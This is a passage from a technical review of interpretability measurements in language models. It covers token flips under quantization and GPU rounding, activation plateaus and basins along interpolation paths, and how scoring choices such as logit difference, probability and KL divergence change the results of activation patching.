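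| Median flips per unit of total variation lies between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation per root of KL, token by token, stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |
| Flips per $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ follow, within 15%, from how unevenly KL falls across tokens | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The range allowed for total variation was wide, so passing that test is weak evidence, but the observed values of 0.98 to 1.05 are more convincing. The test that every model failed was stricter than Felicio's original claim, which concerned averages over models, and only 38% of the earlier combinations of model and corpus would have passed it. The failure was still substantial. Some methods deviated from the shared curve by as much as 43%, mainly because pruning spread divergence more evenly across tokens than rounding did. The median deviation fell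 from 7.5% to 2.7% when measured against total variation instead, but Felicio made this comparison after seeing the failure.

The other set used three models from outside the study on four corpora, and included compressed formats that people deploy. Of 38 such cases, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio had registered a prediction that the median ratio would be at least 0.99, but on code it was 0.905 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, total variation had a median error between 9.5% and 15.6%, depending on the model, and KL between 34% and 53%. Mistral-Nemo missed the 10% target for total variation. An 8-bit floating-point format remains untested because it produced infinite or undefined logits in 10 of 12 runs.

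### How far the result carries over to changed activations

KV-cache quantization, which changes activations directly, accounts for 110 of the 802 copies. Its flip rates were within 1.4% of the curve shared by the other methods, so the result extends beyond changes in weights.

However, rounding a cache isn't aimed at any particular answer, whereas an experimenter who patches in an activation to turn "Rome" into "Paris" is trying to move the margin in one direction. In Felicio's compressed models, the margin fell about as often as it rose, with decreases making up a median of 50.4% of changes.

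Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at each of 100 positions, and an intervention lowers the 0.9 to 0.55 every time. Total variation is 0.35 and no token flips, so the ratio of flip rate to total variation is zero. A slightly stronger intervention that lowers the 0.9 to 0.45 gives a total variation of 0.45 and flips every token, so the ratio is 2.2. Because the shift is the same at every position in this example, the ratio depends almost entirely on whether the leading token's probability falls below 0.5.

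In Felicio's data, removing whole layers, which has a more systematic effect than the other methods, caused 5.5% fewer flips than the shared curve predicted. It was the only method whose difference from the curve remained significant after statistical correction. Felicio advises checking fine-tuned models separately. The same caution applies to activation patching, for which the study has no data.

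### Rounding error across GPUs and batch sizes

A model's activations also change without compression or editing, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0, because rounding removes each small number in turn.

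Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many requests they process together (the batch size). The same model and prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits on two machines. These rounding differences shrink as the number format becomes more precise, from BF16, which stores 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, to FP16, which stores 10, and FP32, which stores 23.

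Yuan and colleagues ran four models from 2024 and early 2025 under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning. In BF16, its answers to more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

They also reported the leading probabilities from two BF16 runs at the point where the texts first differed. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. These figures give a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats and a total variation of about 0.03. The margin between the two words was 0.125 nats in the first run and practically zero in the second. The top token therefore changed with almost no divergence, which the theory allows close to a tie.

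Later work has found the same pattern on other hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of GPU on three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs, and the texts first differed after an average of 65 to 208 tokens. The median margin at that point was 0.125 nats, which is exactly the gap between adjacent BF16 values for logits between 16 and 32. The median margin over all positions was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model.

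(Some apparent hardware effects have a duller cause. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard prompt contained the current date. Runs that continued past midnight therefore had different inputs, which produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems that had nothing to do with the GPUs.)

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same sequences one at a time and in batches of 32, and repeated the one-at-a-time run as a control. The control produced no flips. Over 32,640 steps, batching caused 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. BF16 had a typical disturbance eight times larger than FP16 and about seven times as many flips, which fits the prediction that the number of flips grows in proportion to how far the margin moves.

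Their results also show how easily a test can miss the problem. Batching changed the margin at more than half of all steps with sequences of 256 tokens. With 512 tokens, it never changed the margin at any batch size they tried, apparently because the software happened to add the numbers in the same order.

The rounding that matters happens mostly between operations. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, inspected the low-level instructions that GPUs execute and found that most operations already calculate in 32 bits internally but lose precision when they store their results in 16 bits for the next operation. Later layers then amplify the error. When Zhu and colleagues ran everything in 32 bits and cut off digits between operations, keeping more digits reduced the share of changed answers.

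A far smaller internal disturbance can still flip a token. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement software that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU, but only for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It eliminated the differences between GPUs on 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and on the other, a single token out of 381,426 flipped. They traced the flip to the attention output in the first layer, which differed by about $6\times10^{-8}$ on one type of GPU. That difference grew through the network until, at one position, two tokens tied exactly on one GPU and differed by 0.0000038 nats on the others. The final answer stayed the same on all three GPUs.

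### How rare flips add up over a long text

Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of a flip at one token by comparing two distributions, the margins $g$ and the shifts $\Delta$ in the margin between two GPUs:

$$p = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[P(g<|\Delta|)\big].$$

For each size of shift, they find the share of positions whose margin is smaller. As in Felicio's estimate, the factor of one half leaves out shifts away from the runner-up. If every token has the same independent chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens flips is

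$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If a disturbance flips each token independently with probability 0.0005, the probability that it changes a 2,000-token text is $1-0.9995^{2000}\approx 0.63$. At the same rate, it changes about 10% of 200-token texts and more than 99% of 10,000-token texts. The formula doesn't measure how much the texts differ after they diverge.

Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. That is fairly close for a formula with no fitted constants, given that measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%. Part of the overestimate may come from the formula's assumption that flips are independent. In Felicio's tests of speculative decoding, disagreements between two models came in clusters, and clustered flips affect fewer texts than the same number scattered at random.

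Researchers disagree on whether there is a safe level of noise. Zhu and colleagues describe a threshold below which a model absorbs rounding error and above which changed answers increase sharply. Cooper and colleagues find no such threshold. Below about 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin under $x$ was nearly proportional to $x$, so reducing noise tenfold should reduce flips tenfold, however small the noise already is.

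The figures from Zhu and colleagues fit the gradual account better than their own account of a sharp threshold. For Qwen3-8B, they report the mean squared error in the model's final vector and the share of answers that changed. Between two of their more precise methods, the mean squared error fell by a factor of 6.5, from $2.2\times10^{-5}$ to $3.4\times10^{-6}$, so the root-mean-square error fell by a factor of about 2.5. The share of changed answers fell by a similar factor of 2.3, from 2.87% to 1.25%. With a sharp threshold, that share should have stayed about the same or fallen nearly to zero. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because at most 0.01% of answers changed in full 32-bit arithmetic.

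### What a flip costs

A changed text can still reach the right answer. On the 500 mathematics problems where Yuan and colleagues saw more than 90% of texts diverge in BF16, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across set-ups. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, the standard deviation was 9.15 points. Each AIME problem accounts for 3.3 points of accuracy, so a few changed answers can change it substantially.

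Final answers can also change without much effect on average accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using a 32-bit run as the reference. In BF16, 8% to 17% of answers differed from the 32-bit answers, depending on the model. Their more precise method removed nearly all of these differences. They report no systematic change in accuracy, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

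A model that flips less can still be less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model with a penalty for narrow margins. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty cut flips from 197 to 128 on generated answers to GSM8K problems, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The penalty made near-ties rarer but didn't change the rounding error, and the remaining flips still had a median margin of 0.125 nats.

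Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also accounts for the size of the activations each weight multiplies. At the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, the two methods had nearly equal flip rates, but magnitude pruning lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and Wanda gained 4.8. This is one model on one benchmark, but it shows that neither the divergence nor the number of flips determines the change in accuracy. In a flip rate, a change from "so" to "thus" counts as much as a change from 7 to 9 in the middle of a calculation.

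## Noise and interpolation in activation space

Compression and rounding disturb a whole model at once, by amounts that nobody chooses. Researchers can also move a single activation in small steps along a chosen path and record how the rest of the model responds at each step. In many experiments, the response stays small at first and then rises abruptly, rather than growing in proportion to the size of the move. This pattern suggests that the model sorts its activations into discrete classes, though it could also come from the measure the researchers use.

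### Moving one activation along a path

The experimenter runs a prompt through the model and takes the residual-stream vector at the last token, usually after an early layer. They replace it with a slightly different vector, let the remaining layers run as usual, and repeat this with larger and larger changes. They can move the vector towards random noise, towards the activation from another prompt, or along a direction that represents a concept, such as the average difference between sentences about men and sentences about women.

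A straight move from activation $A$ to activation $B$ passes through the vectors $A + t(B-A)$, with $t$ rising from 0 to 1. This usually changes the vector's length as well as its direction, so some researchers rotate the vector instead:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,d,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the activation's length and $d$ is a vector of length one at right angles to it. At 0° the activation is the original one, and at 90° it points entirely along $d$.

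The response is either the KL divergence between the original and perturbed output distributions or the *L2 distance* (straight-line distance) between the two runs' vectors at a late layer. Only the KL divergence includes the effect of the unembedding and softmax.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gave GPT-2 small ten-token excerpts of web text and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer towards random directions. The KL divergence from the original output distribution barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. That is a large rotation, since at 40° the random part of the vector is 0.64 times as long as the original activation. They called this flat stretch an *activation plateau*, meaning a region around a normal activation in which changes have little effect downstream.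 The plateau disappeared when they started from a random vector instead of one the model had produced.

A theory about how models store concepts motivated the search for plateaus. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap slightly and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. Such a model would need to suppress this noise to compute with its features, so small random changes to its activations should have little effect.

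Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another prompt's activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. This result is now in doubt because the directions in the comparison involved subtracting the starting activation, so each move removed part of the original as well as adding something new (Lee, 2024). Lee and Heimersheim (2024) introduced a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying that baseline effects might largely explain the difference, but did not withdraw the finding about plateaus around real activations.

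Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between pairs of prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations and measured L2 distance after the last layer. In one pair, the top prediction was "quiet" for "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" for "The house at the end of the street was in".

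In Qwen2-0.5B, the output for pairs like this barely changed except for a jump somewhere in the middle. Janiak and colleagues called the areas on either side of the jump *stable regions*. For pairs with similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. They concluded that similar prompts tend to share a region and that activations from different regions lead to different next-token predictions.

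They then repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became steeper with training and with model size. They also measured the steepest slope of each curve separately, so this pattern was not just a product of averaging many curves. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

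### The plateau-breaking angle

In that later work, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the size of the plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation. For 30 five-token prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B without changing its length, then measured L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. They skipped the last layer because it behaves unusually.

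Their main quantity is the *plateau-breaking angle*, the smallest rotation at which the median response over the 30 prompts exceeds a threshold. The threshold is half the maximum response of the less responsive of two directions. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but KL sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached it and others crossed it after very little rotation.

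Models were already known to be more sensitive to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a model is more sensitive to two concept directions, such as wealth and gender, than to mixtures of them. If only the overall size of a change matters, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. If the model responds to each concept separately, the mixture breaks it at a larger angle, because it only partly aligns with each direction.

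They fit the results with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

The angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are those at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, and $\alpha$ is the angle at which their mixture does. The mixture is set by $\varphi$, which runs from 0° (all of one direction) to 90° (all of the other). When the exponent $p$ is 2, only overall size matters. As $p$ approaches infinity, the response comes to depend on whichever direction reaches its own threshold first.

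Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. An even mixture then breaks it at 30° if $p$ is 2, at 31.5° if $p$ is 2.3, and at 45° in the limit where the thresholds are entirely separate.

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
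| Sparse autoencoder | A second network trained to split activations into a few active parts | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions that change a later layer most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | Directions in which ordinary activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
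| Random | Drawn evenly from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The comparison with random differences is the most informative because those directions also come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held in five other models, at other layers, and with KL instead of L2 distance.

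This is good evidence that the models treat some directions differently from others, but the effect is small. In the example above, a $p$ of 2.3 delays the mixture by 1.5° out of a possible 15°, far less than if each concept had a separate switch. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that 2.3 is probably too low, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions moderately. They put little weight on the specific values, however, and even a $p$ of 3.4 would move the mixture only to about 35°.

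The plateau-breaking angle does not show that the response changes suddenly, because a response that rose in a straight line would also reach half its maximum at some angle. The exponent describes how that angle varies with direction, and it could be the same whether the response rises gradually or abruptly.

The researchers offer two other explanations for why plateaus occur. Training may have made the models robust around ordinary activations, or the models may push unusual activations back towards their normal range. They also report that, in preliminary tests, searching for the directions with the highest $p$ turned up some that do not otherwise behave like features.

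### A step-like curve without any later layers

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a problem with using KL to detect plateaus. When they changed the final layer's activation linearly, just before the unembedding, the KL curve still looked like a step, even though no transformer layers remained to correct the change. They suspected that KL or softmax produced the shape, and used L2 distance for their main results.

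For example, suppose a model has only two possible tokens, and the logit of one minus the logit of the other falls from 6 to −6 in four equal steps.

| Logit difference (nats) | Probability of the original leader | KL from the start (nats) | Total variation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.02 | 0.95 |
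| −6 | 0.002 | 5.97 | 1.00 |

Each of the four steps changes the logit difference by exactly 3 nats, but the KL divergence grows by 0.04, 0.64, 2.34 and 2.95. The KL divergence therefore looks like it has a plateau over the first quarter of the path, although the logit difference changes at the same rate throughout.

The slope of the curve has a simple form. If $s$ is the amount by which the logit difference has fallen, $p_1$ the leader's original probability and $q_1$ its current one, then

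$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{ds} = p_1 - q_1.$$

With two tokens, the right-hand side is the probability that has moved so far. Almost none has moved at first, so KL is nearly flat. Most of it moves near the point where the two tokens are equally likely, and after that KL keeps rising by almost one nat for every nat of logit difference. Total variation, by contrast, levels off at both ends, so softmax alone can turn a linear change in logits into the flat, steep, flat pattern that seems to indicate two discrete states.

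The length of the apparent plateau depends on how confident the model was at the start. A fall of 3 nats from an initial difference of 6 nats produces a KL of only 0.04, while a fall of 1 nat from an initial difference of 1 nat produces 0.11. Plateaus measured by KL can therefore differ because the model's initial confidence differed, rather than because the layers in between treated the activations differently. If random vectors tend to produce less confident predictions than real activations do, they would show shorter plateaus for this reason alone.

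### Plateaus measured inside the model

Softmax cannot fully explain the contrast between real and random starting points in Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment, because the contrast also appears in the L2 distance between late-layer activations. When they perturbed layer 12, the last layer of GPT-2 small, instead of layer 2, the difference between directions towards real activations and random directions disappeared. That difference should have remained if the unembedding and softmax had caused it.

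The test is consistent with what Giglemiani and colleagues found at the end of the same model. The output function can produce a step-like curve for every direction, while the layers before it make some directions cross the step earlier than others. But the later doubts about the baseline concern the same comparison of directions, so the test provides little evidence about what caused the difference.

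The curves from Janiak and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they show jumps in a vector before it reaches the unembedding. "Plateau" can be a misleading name, though, because the model reduces the effect of small changes without removing it. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the L2 distance in GPT-2 small rises from the very start, roughly linearly and with a slope that varies from case to case, and then becomes much steeper.

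The steep part of the curve seems to build up over many layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) interpolated between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large and recorded the activation after every layer. They scored each point by its distance from one endpoint divided by the sum of its distances from both, which gives a straight line when the activation moves evenly between them. Each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and made the middle steeper.

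To find out which components caused the plateaus, they held the output of either the attention heads or the MLPs at its average over the whole path. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without normalisation, so normalisation isn't essential either. They also measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, and found that this sensitivity peaks at the boundary.

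Smooth layers can produce such a boundary. In an invented example, let $s$ be an activation's position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose every layer changes it to $3s^2-2s^3$, a gentle S-shaped curve. An activation that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while one that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.97. The slope at the midpoint rises from 1.5 after one layer to about 7.6 after five, so the combined curve looks like a switch.

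Another finding counts against a single switch. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates, the MLP units that control how much signal passes, that changed sign along a path in Qwen2-0.5B. In the last layer, hundreds or thousands changed sign while the output crossed what appeared to be one boundary.

### Basins in current models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle centred on zero, passed every point through a few layers, and measured how fast the result changed with the angle. Where the result changes slowly, the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle. The researchers call such a stretch a *basin*. They measured this between layers, so softmax cannot have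 created the pattern.

When a circle passed through two activations from real text, a stretch of high speed usually separated them. Artificial activations with the same overall statistics generally shared a single basin. A classifier that used only the height of this barrier could tell real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agrees with the 2024 results on stable regions and extends them to newer models. (An earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, had already reported that activations in its lower layers behave as if something were attracting them, but judged this from a projection onto very few dimensions.)

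Finlayson and colleagues also moved activations from English text along a direction towards Chinese and recorded the model's most likely next token at each point. Activations in one basin produced English tokens, and those in the other produced Chinese ones.

They then tested whether aiming for a basin changes the language better than adding a fixed vector. For each token, they sized the change so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed size they had tuned on other data, using 10,000 tokens of web text for the comparison.

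| Method | Greedy tokens in Chinese | Probability on Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, tuned | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Aimed at the basin | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Best size for each token, chosen with hindsight | 82.4% | 80.3% |

The improvement appears in both the chosen tokens and the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which one is scored. The gain is modest, but it comes from intervening on activations, not just describing their geometry. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the slowest point of a basin is not always the best place to put an activation.

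In another experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was asked why the sky is blue. Moving only the first activation of its response into a basin associated with refusals made the model refuse to answer. Most experiments of this kind measure only the next token, but here a change at one position altered the whole response.

### Why a boundary need not be where an answer is selected

All these experiments show that the output can change quickly in some parts of activation space and slowly in others. They are poorly suited to testing the further claim that the model chooses its answer at the boundary.

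In the example of the house at the end of the street, the two prompts differ in their last word, and the path begins after the first layer. Moving along it gradually replaces the information that the last word was "very" with the information that it was "in". The prediction changes from "quiet" to "a" because the model is processing a different word. The boundary may therefore mark where later layers begin to process the activation as "in" instead of "very", rather than where the model switches between two answers to the same question.

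The experiment in which basins matched English and Chinese tokens is even further from question answering. To isolate the role of the MLPs, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the earlier text except a start-of-sequence marker, so the model had no question to answer. Their plot also marks boundaries within a single script, where the greedy token presumably changed but the language did not. If so, a basin can determine which language the model writes in without determining which word it chooses.

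If the output jumps halfway between two activations at layer 2, the position of the jump depends on everything the later layers do, and in GPT-2 Large all of them appear to contribute. The position of a boundary along the path therefore also doesn't show which layer produces it. Interventions that carry information about a particular task from one run to another can be a more direct way to investigate this.

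Even where the top token changes can be hard to read from these curves. Janiak and colleagues plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions and found that it jumped much as the L2 distance did. But they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides where the two logits were equal. If the difference went from +4 to −1, the logits would be equal at 0.8 on the rescaled axis, not 0.5. A third token could also have the highest logit for part of the interpolation.

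The model's answer can also flip inside a plateau. One measure Heimersheim and Mendel tried was the angle at which KL exceeds 0.5 nats. The earlier flip from Paris to Rome had about a hundredth of that KL, so it would look like no response on their curves. If the model starts out very confident, its answer flips only above 0.5 nats, so the curve would cross the threshold while the model was still giving its original answer.

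## How the choice of score changes an activation patching result

Activation patching can test more specific claims than noise or interpolation can, because the experimenter chooses what differs between the two runs. But most patches restore only part of the clean run's output, so the result depends on how the experimenter scores a partial change. The same patch can get 0 on one common score and 0.68 on another.

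### Five scores for one patch

The example below reuses the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, with invented logits. We assume that only "Paris", "Rome" and "the" have a real chance of coming next.

| Run | Paris | Rome | the | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.867 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Patched | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.212 |

The earlier recovery formula used the logit difference, but it can use any other score. For the KL divergence from the clean run, the clean value is zero, so recovery is one minus the ratio of the patched divergence to the corrupted divergence. The five common scores give these results for the patch.

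| Score | What it measures | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Whether "Paris" is the top token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer probability | How likely the model is to output "Paris" | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.212 | 0.23 |
| Logit difference | How strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome" | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.38 |
| Log probability | The probability of "Paris" in proportional terms | −0.14 | −4.14 | −1.55 | 0.65 |
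| KL from the clean run | How far the whole distribution is from the clean one | 0 | 3.40 | 1.09 | 0.68 |

The patch multiplied the probability of "Paris" by 13, and another factor of four would bring it to the clean value. The patch therefore closed most of the gap in log probability but less than half of it in plain probability. The KL score is close to the log probability score because KL averages differences in log probability, weighted by the clean run's probabilities, and "Paris" has 87% of that weight.

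The scores can also rank two patches in opposite orders. Suppose a second patch leaves "Paris" at 0 and lowers "Rome" from 4 to 0. It recovers more than the first patch by logit difference (0.50), but less by probability (0.11), log probability (0.48) and KL (0.54). The choice of score would therefore change which component an experimenter identified as more important.

After the second patch the top token is "the". A flip rate that counts any changed answer would include this case, but one that requires the clean run's answer would not. The clean run's answer can itself be wrong, so *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) splits flips by direction. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a patch breaks 40 right answers and corrects 40 wrong ones, accuracy stays at 80%, but the patch has broken 5% of the right answers and corrected 20% of the wrong ones.

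### Why the logit difference is the usual default

When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum, so apart from the normalisation step, a component that writes +1 to the logit difference raises it by 1 regardless of what the other components wrote. But adding 2 to one logit might raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

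The logit difference also leaves out changes unrelated to the choice under study. In the *indirect object identification* task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". An attention head that raises the logits of all names makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. As Zhang and Nanda point out, subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels the head's effect.

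Log probability can't distinguish the two kinds of head. It also has little room to rise once the right answer is the top token, even if that answer's logit keeps growing relative to the others.

The logit difference can be misleading too, because damage can look like recovery. Suppose a patch damages the computation so badly that all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary get the same logit. In the Paris example, the logit difference would rise from −4 to 0, a recovery of 0.5, though the patch has restored nothing. The probability of "Paris" would fall from 0.016 to 0.00002, and the KL divergence from the clean run would rise from 3.4 to about 10.4 nats, so both scores would get worse.

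Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately. Another remedy is to require a minimum total probability for the answer labels. Thavarasa and Sukumar (*Test, then Route*, 2026) studied how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They counted a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together had a probability of at least 0.30 after the patch. Under this rule, replacing an activation with a random vector of the same length flipped only about 2% of answers.

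When a question has more than two possible answers, a difference between two logits compares the correct answer with only one of the others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options. It checks whether the correct option gets the highest logit, and also measures how much that logit changed relative to the average change across all four. The second score includes the effect of components that support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

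Recovery can also fall below 0, when the patch pushes the output further from the clean run, or above 1, when it overshoots. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an average of 1.38 for one group of prompts in StableLM-2 1.6B, with values of about 1 or more in every layer. The paper scored only the correct token's logit, which can overshoot just because the patch raised many logits together. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, and a logit difference would have cancelled out such a shift.

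### What answer probability missed in GPT-2

The best-known comparison of these scores is by Zhang and Nanda (2023). The models they used are now old, and the largest has 6 billion parameters, but the two researchers tested whether a different score would have changed some influential conclusions.

One claim was that a model retrieves a fact mainly in its middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at every token, five adjacent layers at a time, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

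| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped the subject for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added Gaussian noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the effect is larger at the last token under both scores, but the two positions are nearly equal under the logit difference. With Gaussian noise, which position has the larger effect depends on the score.

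The curvature of softmax may explain part of the gap. If only two answers are possible, a patch that moves the logit difference from −4 to −2 raises the answer's probability by 0.10, and one that moves it from −4 to 0 raises it by 0.48. The second effect is twice as large as the first in logit difference but almost five times as large in probability. Measuring by probability therefore makes the location with the larger effect stand out more, at least until the answer becomes likely.

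Scoring by probability can also miss components that act against the right answer. Earlier work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small found two attention heads that lower the correct name's logit. Zhang and Nanda looked for these heads by swapping names in the prompt, copying each head's clean output into the corrupted run, and flagging any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

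In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The cutoff for flagging a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, which meant a head had to push the probability almost to zero. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022, so the probability score missed it, but the logit difference and KL both flagged it.

Replacing all the names with unrelated ones cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. The probability score then missed both heads because the probability could hardly fall any further, while the logit difference could still detect them. This limit applies to any model, since no probability can fall below zero.

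KL can also miss heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, they found three helpful heads and both harmful ones using the logit difference, the same three helpful heads but neither harmful one using KL, and only one helpful head using probability. On another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, they found five, three and four helpful heads using the three scores, with only three heads common to all of them.

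A score that divides by a small probability can produce sharp peaks. Zhang and Nanda reran an arithmetic experiment whose original score divided the rise in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. The score had a very sharp peak at certain layers, which they attributed to the usually tiny denominator. If the probability starts at 0.0001, a rise to 0.01 scores 99 and a rise to 0.02 scores 199, although the right answer remains very unlikely in both cases.

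### How a threshold creates a sharp layer

Suppose an experimenter patches one layer at a time with activations from another run, called the donor run. The logit difference is 2 before patching and −2 in the donor run, and patching successive layers gives recoveries of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8. A second prompt has the same recoveries, but its logit difference is 1 before patching and −3 in the donor run.

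| Layer | Recovery | Logit difference, first prompt | Flip | Logit difference, second prompt | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.6 | No | 0.6 | No |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | No | −0.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.2 | No | −0.8 | Yes |
| D | 0.55 | −0.2 | Yes | −1.2 | Yes |
| E | 0.80 | −1.2 | Yes | −2.2 | Yes |

On the first prompt, the flips jump from 0 to 1 between layers C and D, which makes D look like the place where the model settles its answer. By logit difference, the step from C to D is one of the smallest in the table. On the second prompt the jump comes two layers earlier, and the only thing that changed is the starting point. With two possible answers, the flip happens once

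$$\text{recovery} > \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}}},$$

which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.25 for the second.

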